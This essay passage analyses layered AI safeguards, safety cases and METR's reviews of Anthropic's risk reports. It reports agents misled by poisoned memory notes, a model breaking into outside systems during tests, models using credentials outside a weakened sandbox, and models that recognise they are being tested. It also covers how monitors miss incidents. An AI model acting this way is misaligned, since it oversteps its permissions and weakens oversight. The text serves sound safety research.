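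Refusals learned in text may also fail to carry over to image generation. Show-o2 refused none of the requests for harmful images, but about two-thirds of its responses still counted as safe because the images it produced were harmless.

A second benchmark, *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), includes requests whose parts are harmless separately. It tests models by requesting the same harmful pictures in different ways. GPT-5 produced harmful output 26.4% of the time when the request was a written description, and 34.8% when it had to combine several innocent-looking images. A filter that checks each image separately would find little to flag. GPT-5's rates were lower, between 5.5% and 12.7%, in the three kinds of task answered in text, but those requests were different, so the gap between text and image outputs is less certain.

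### When safeguards share a weakness

Developers use several safeguards because any one can fail. This helps less if the safeguards fail in the same cases.

Suppose a company has three safeguards, and each misses 10% of dangerous cases. If they fail independently, all three miss the same case 1 time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose a shared weakness defeats all three in 2% of dangerous cases. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 8% of the remaining cases. If those remaining misses are independent, all three safeguards fail together in about 2.1% of dangerous cases, roughly twenty times as often as before.

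| | Independent layers | Layers with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by each layer when tested alone | 10% | 10% |
| Missed by all three | 0.1% | about 2.1% |
| Expected failures in 500 tests of the whole system | 0.5 | about 10 |

The first row is the same in both columns, so testing one layer at a time can't distinguish the two situations, however many tests there are. The situations differ in which cases the layers miss together. Testing the complete system would reveal this fairly quickly, provided that the tests include cases that trigger the shared weakness. A fourth layer with the same weakness wouldn't help, since the 2% would still get through.

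New capabilities can give several safeguards the same weakness. For example, if an agent's memory contains a false note that the user is a licensed pharmacist, the model, the filter and the employee who reviews the conversation may all rely on it and become less strict.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether seven methods for making models safe share weaknesses. They considered seven conditions that could make a method fail, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that learns to deceive early in training. Three methods that are easy to adopt now (training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one) could all fail under the same five conditions. Six of the seven methods depended on models carrying their safety training over well to new situations.

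This analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It also leaves out monitoring, which is probably one of the layers most different from training. The same table gives reason for hope, because two methods had largely complementary weaknesses. One has AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, and the other adjusts a model's internal activity directly. A developer could choose layers for their differences instead of adding more of the same kind.

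### Why testing capabilities separately isn't enough

Capabilities that are harmless separately can be dangerous when combined. For example, an agent can leak private files if it can both read them and send messages, but not if it can do only one of these.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal proof of this. Write cl(A) for everything a system can eventually do if it starts with the set of capabilities A, and let f be a forbidden outcome that requires both u₁ and u₂. Then

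cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Checking u₁ and u₂ separately finds no route to f. Spera acknowledges that the example is deliberately minimal and that the phenomenon was already familiar in computer security. The proof shows that separate checks cannot guarantee that a combination is safe, but not that any particular combination is dangerous.

Spera examined 900 records of models using several tools and found such joint requirements in 42.6% of them. The tasks were ordinary, so the figure doesn't measure danger. Spera also offers an efficient method for calculating everything a set of capabilities can reach, and Spera's company has applied for a patent on it. The method requires a complete list of what each combination makes possible. OpenAI's agents used their permission to install software to create a message board, a possibility nobody had listed.

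Real incidents fit this pattern. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a review of security incidents involving agents, notes that controls that look acceptable separately can leave a route out when combined. However, testing every combination soon takes a lot of work. The five capabilities in the table at the start of this section form 26 combinations of two or more, and the contents of a memory can vary endlessly.

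### The inability argument

For years, developers could rely on the *inability argument*, which holds that a model is safe because it cannot perform dangerous tasks, whatever its safeguards. The argument is strong when its premise is true. Jailbreaks and stolen weights then matter much less, because an attacker who defeats every safeguard still cannot use the model for those tasks.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives examples of how to state such arguments. One is that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". A control argument is that the system could cause serious harm, but restrictions prevent it. This also requires showing that nobody will remove the restrictions or steal the weights.

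As models improve, developers have to move from the first kind of argument to the second. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives an example from biology. A benchmark released in July 2024 included a section on finding errors in laboratory instructions. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on that section, compared with about 79% for human experts who could use the internet. A high score doesn't prove that a model could help make a weapon, but the developer can no longer cite a low score as evidence that it couldn't.

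A tolerable safeguard failure rate can become too high as a model grows more capable, even if the safeguards get no worse. As an invented example, suppose a model without safeguards would complete a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, and its safeguards fail in 10% of attempts. If the two are independent, 0.1% of attempts succeed. If the model's success rate without safeguards rises to 80% and the safeguards stay the same, 8% succeed. To get back to 0.1%, the safeguards would have to fail no more than once in 800 attempts.

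A model can also gain abilities it lacked without being improved itself, for instance when a developer connects it to the web or other tools. Evidence of what a model cannot do alone therefore doesn't show what the finished product cannot do.

UniSAFE probably contains an example of a model that seems safer on a task because it is bad at it. The open model OmniGen2 produced harmful pictures from 55.8% of written descriptions but from only 26.1% of requests to combine images, while GPT-5 showed the reverse pattern. OmniGen2 may simply be bad at combining images, and Lee and colleagues caution that their risk scores do not separate good safety from failure to follow instructions. If inability does explain the lower rate, a more capable successor could become less safe even if it were no more willing to help.

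Monitoring that relies on reading a model's reasoning may weaken at the same time, if models can do more without writing it down.

### Capabilities that strengthen safeguards

New capabilities can also strengthen safeguards. A model with memory has more evidence about its user. Someone who asks about medication doses today may have mentioned suicide last week, and a chatbot without memory of that conversation can't connect the two. OpenAI uses memory as a safeguard by keeping notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next.

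*Recalling Too Well* (2026) studied how memory affects sycophancy and concluded that memory systems "correct as readily as they corrupt". It reports correction rates of 72% to 87% on a set of moral questions and 38% to 43% on scientific ones. The effect depends on what the memory records. With one memory system, sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant had pushed back in the earlier conversation. With another, the rate hardly changed, which suggests that the system kept the user's claims and lost the assistant's objections.

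Memory also gives monitors something to inspect. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks what an agent has retrieved from memory before the agent replies. In two sets of tests, it caught 97.0% and 98.4% of the cases in which memory would have caused a violation. When the monitor flags a problem, the agent can drop the suspicious items or answer without its memory. These figures don't account for false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every memory would score 100%. Still, an unsafe reply that depends on a retrieved note is easier to anticipate than one that comes from the weights alone.

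### Keeping capabilities apart

Designers can also avoid combining every capability in one system, since many jobs don't require the most capable model available. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends limiting the autonomy, generality or intelligence of systems that perform safety-critical work. A robotic lawn mower, for example, is highly autonomous but neither general nor very intelligent, so it can't do much harm outside the garden.

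Some products already separate capabilities or information. OpenAI and Anthropic offer memories confined to one project, which should stop a permission given for a coding task from carrying over to payroll work. Kasneci and Kasneci would let the model propose actions but leave authorisation to separate software. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones would need a person's confirmation, and high-risk ones an independent check. The agent couldn't use its notes to switch off the check, because it wouldn't control it.

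Restricting what an agent may save can also reduce failures. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) found that once an agent had rewritten a user's mistaken claim as guidance for itself, it reused that guidance even on unrelated subjects. Editing the saved guidance, or firmly instructing the agent not to save it, reduced failures to the level seen in a single session.

Keeping capabilities separate is difficult partly for commercial reasons. People want an assistant that remembers them and can act for them, and Bogen points out that memory also makes it harder for customers to switch to a rival. A company that separates these capabilities may lose users to one that combines them.

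### Checking earlier forecasts

Some of the many warnings that safeguards are about to fail are now old enough to check. Around the start of 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which develops tests of such safeguards, predicted in the Transformer article that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". These arguments hold that a model is safe because it isn't capable of causing serious harm. The prediction was about right for hacking, judging by Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It looks premature for the danger that models might pursue harmful aims of their own, since METR still attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited capabilities in October 2026.

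*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, an essay from spring 2025, predicted that agents with lasting memory would behave differently as they accumulated beliefs. Its example was an agent that concludes some AI systems count as people and then applies its values in a new way. The later experiments support the general prediction with a more mundane example, in which agents remembered that somebody didn't like being asked for confirmation.

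## What would justify confidence in existing safeguards?

The best reason for confidence is that researchers using different methods keep finding the same improvement. OpenAI's newer models did much better than GPT-4o in Transluce's simulated crises, FAR.AI's persuasion test, the scripted conversation with Lee, and Moore and colleagues' replays of real conversations. The four tests have different flaws. People scored the replies to Lee, and Moore and colleagues used messages from users who really were in trouble, so neither a lenient automated judge nor an unrealistic simulated user can explain all the results.

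This agreement covers only harms that developers already knew about. Chatbots' handling of delusions and suicidal users had attracted wide publicity, and FAR.AI had already published its persuasion test. A developer could have trained specifically for these problems and this test, so the gains are weaker evidence about harms that nobody has publicised.

Companies can also repair the models they host. Experts now need much longer to get past some systems' safeguards. After Claude broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic changed its safeguards within about a month. It blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. But Anthropic had described both faults in documents published with earlier models, so knowing about them had not been enough to prevent the incidents.

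Repairs also depend on someone noticing the problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of the same name, notes that Anthropic had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. When the company found the gap, it raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

Some tests of agents also show large improvements. In November 2026, Anthropic reported how often its models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. The test is useful because it measures what a model does when its permissions fail to contain it, as they did before the Hugging Face attack.

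Mythos 5.2 may have scored better because it often suspected it was being tested, though Opus 5.5 did about as well while apparently voicing less suspicion. Even a 3.1% rate of going outside the sandbox is high for an agent that works all day. At that rate, if each scenario were an independent opportunity, an agent would have about a 50% chance of going outside its sandbox at least once in 22 scenarios. Ordinary work should offer fewer opportunities, because Anthropic deliberately weakened this sandbox.

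Some people who know the models well partly share this confidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones.

### How a safety case combines evidence

No test covers every condition, so a developer who claims that a system is safe has to combine many pieces of evidence. In a safety case, the developer starts with the claim that the system is safe for a stated use, divides that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. A critic can then see which evidence the conclusion depends on most.

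Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains an argument of this kind. To show that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is unlikely, Anthropic makes eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without being noticed.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that is pervasive but still unknown is very unlikely.
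4. The expected harm from severe unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. Safeguards such as monitoring and sandboxes would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. They are somewhat likely to prevent one from pervasive unknown misalignment.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen.
8. The risk that somebody has deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

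Anthropic bases the third claim on four kinds of evidence: experience with its earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, an analysis of how it trained these models, and an assessment of their behaviour. It concludes from each alone only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they support "very unlikely", provided they are reasonably independent.

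Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a model is safe, and each of four arguments would triple those odds on its own. If the arguments are independent, the odds become 81 to 1, which leaves about a 1% chance that the model is unsafe. If all four rest on the same observation, they count as only one, so the odds become 3 to 1 and the chance is 25%.

Anthropic's four arguments probably overlap. Its experience with earlier models comes partly from testing them, and if models can recognise tests, those results could be distorted as well as the newer ones. Anthropic lists this problem, called evaluation awareness, among the limitations of its argument. It also warns that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find than it expects.

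### Conditions nobody tested

If a safety case leaves out untested conditions, its conclusion depends on an unstated assumption about them. Suppose tests cover 95% of a product's use and show a harm rate there of at most 0.1%. The tested use contributes at most 0.095% to the overall rate, but without any assumption about the other 5% of use, the overall rate could be as high as 5.1%. A developer who claims an overall rate below 0.5% is therefore assuming that the harm rate in the untested use is no more than about 8%. This may be reasonable, but readers can judge it only if the developer states it.

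A developer can deal with an untested condition by testing it, preventing it, or giving reasons why it makes no difference. For example, a bank whose assistant has no memory doesn't need to test the assistant with six months of saved notes. But the bank should write into its safety case that adding memory would invalidate the approval.

Some conditions also change gradually during use. Kasneci and Kasneci want safety cases to report measurements over time under realistic working conditions. They also want developers to decide in advance when a slow build-up of risk requires action, such as restricting what the system can do or stopping it from saving new memories.

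### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

In October 2025, Anthropic published its first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It rated the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment to "low".

METR reviewed the August argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

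The reviewers called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR can consistently agree with Anthropic's rating and criticise its argument, because METR's agreement rests on the models' limitations rather than the strength of the safeguards. That agreement therefore lasts only as long as those limitations do. Any argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm has this weakness.

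Those limitations are also getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not investigate the models afresh. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but changed none of its conclusions.

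METR had reached a similar conclusion in May about a different danger, that models might automate research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey with a small sample, and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

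In November, METR reviewed the same danger in stronger models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the catastrophic risk was low for models as of July 15, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's ratings may all have been correct, but a method that relies on inadequate evidence could easily produce wrong ratings for stronger models.

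### Doubts inside the companies

In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 24, 2026), Axios reported that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

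OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. The first point is a good one, since the main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal.

"Many employees" is vague, and the doubts are about unreleased models, so the report doesn't refute the gains in public chatbots. But it is a reason not to assume those gains will carry over to the next generation.

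*Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Benton, who is joining METR, also thinks that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. If so, the absence of such an incident is weak evidence that Anthropic’s safeguards work.

### Testing the same model under paired conditions

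To measure whether a safety gain lasts, a tester has to change one condition and keep everything else the same. She also needs both the older and the newer model.

In Cisco's tests, single-prompt attacks had a success rate 2 percentage points lower against GPT-5.4 than against GPT-5.2, but sustained attacks had a rate about 1 point higher. The safety gain seems to disappear under sustained attack, although that test was too small to rule out a 2-point gain. The single-prompt and sustained tests also used different requests. A properly paired test would use the same requests for both models and both kinds of attack.

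Using the same requests also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 50 of 500 requests in a short conversation and 65 of 500 in a long one. If the two sets of requests were unrelated, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. But suppose the requests are the same, and the longer conversation turned 20 safe replies harmful and 5 harmful replies safe. If length made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would happen only about 0.4% of the time.

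### Results before and after safeguards

A low rate of harmful replies can mean that safeguards work or that the model doesn't know enough to be dangerous. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that companies should report tests from both before and after they apply safeguards. They illustrated this with four models, all now old:

| Model | Correct answers on a chemistry test | Dangerous chemistry requests fulfilled |
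|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

o1's safety depended more on its safeguards than Gemini 1.5 Pro's did, although the two were about equally safe by the measure in the last column. Someone who got past o1's refusals would reach a more knowledgeable model. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used questions harmless enough for the models to answer, which give only a rough measure of dangerous ability.

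For a current product, a developer could publish results for the model without refusals, then with safety training, then with filters, and then for the complete system. Readers could then see how much each safeguard contributes and how much danger would remain if one failed.

### Reading what agents did

An agent can complete its task and still do damage along the way. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators therefore need to examine the full record of what an agent received, did and produced. A coding agent that makes a minor typing error and one that deletes a whole branch of a project may both be marked "fail". In records from other tests, agents charged or refunded customers more than twice the correct amount.

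Kirgis and colleagues examined records of AI agents taking a test of airline customer service. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused one measure of success to understate the leading agents' abilities by nearly 50%. They also found kinds of failure that would probably be catastrophic in real use, so the scores had made the agents look less dangerous than they were.

A search for rare, serious incidents should miss as few as possible, since people can check the false alarms by hand. This is difficult even for a developer searching its own records. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access to outside systems, and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic widened the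 search to 481 million transcripts only after this discovery.

AI reviewers make errors of their own. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol agents helped investigators read the records of the Hugging Face attack. These agents repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and expressed too much confidence. Major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

An evaluator can estimate how much a search misses by hiding known incidents among the records. If the search finds 40 of 50, it probably misses about a fifth of incidents of that kind. Without such a check, the evaluator can't tell how reassuring it is when a search finds nothing.

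### Predictions registered before release

After an incident, a developer can usually explain why its tests didn't cover that situation. Registering a prediction before release makes this harder. The developer would state how often it expects a particular kind of misconduct, how it will look for cases, and what result would show it was wrong.

If a company predicts that its agent will exceed its permissions in 1 of every 100,000 sessions, it should find about 10 cases in a million sessions. If the prediction is right and the cases are independent, the chance of finding 25 or more is about 1 in 20,000, and so is the chance of finding none. A company that finds none should therefore suspect that its monitoring missed cases before concluding that the agent is safer than predicted.

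OpenAI's predictions from replayed conversations are a step toward justifying confidence in existing safeguards. Thresholds for dangerous abilities can also help if companies don't change them too easily. Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports. It may have had good reasons, but reporting results against both the old and new versions would make progress easier to follow.

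### Keeping benchmarks up to date

Published benchmarks, like public lists of attacks, need regular updates to stay useful. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. Only one updated his benchmark regularly, while the other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

The developers who did not update their benchmarks gave practical reasons. One had meant to maintain his but never learned whether anybody used it, and another needed new data that was hard to get. The developer who did update his benchmark sets an expiry date for each collection of questions. He thinks a question is valid only until he shares it, because models will soon have trained on it.

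The industry participants Li and colleagues interviewed evaluated their own companies' products with internal tests instead of relying on published benchmarks. They updated these tests with red-teaming, user logs and feedback. The tests are more current than published benchmarks, but outsiders can rarely examine them. Li and colleagues recruited mainly through their own contacts and social media, so five interviews can't show how common these practices are.

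As a compromise, an outside body could keep a private set of questions, replace some of them every few months and publish the retired ones. Developers would also have to keep older models available. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a better score came from a safer model or from easier questions.

### Outside assessors and their access

Outsiders can run most of these tests only if companies give them access. Before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access. It tested abilities relevant to AI research and didn't assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. Ten days may be enough to run a set of difficult tasks, but not to find out how an agent behaves after months of use.

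METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than testing one model at its release. It tried such assessments in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers risks from agents that the four companies use internally, which a test of a public chatbot would miss.

Some assessors now work inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to examiners regulators place in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

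In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Greater access can make a report harder for outsiders to check. METR saw extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions, so readers know that important evidence is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

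Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges contrasts this with a bank examiner, whose authority doesn't come from the bank. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

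The objection about authority is hard to answer, since METR can criticise a release but can't stop one. But outside scrutiny can help even without that power. METR published a harsh judgement of Anthropic's argument, and Anthropic found the missed transcripts while preparing to share others with METR.

### Reporting and audit laws

State laws impose some duties that companies can't simply drop. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. It also requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours.

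Incident reports could provide the real-world record needed to check registered predictions. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and a slow weakening of refusals probably wouldn't count as a critical incident. New York's revenue threshold also leaves out smaller developers, whose models may have weaker safeguards. For developers it does cover, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

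Companies also have considerable freedom in what their frameworks promise. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" to its existing safety policy, with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the framework as necessary for flexibility.

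Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028. If auditors check only whether a company follows its own framework, they could approve a company that has never tested its agents with long memories or a weakened sandbox.
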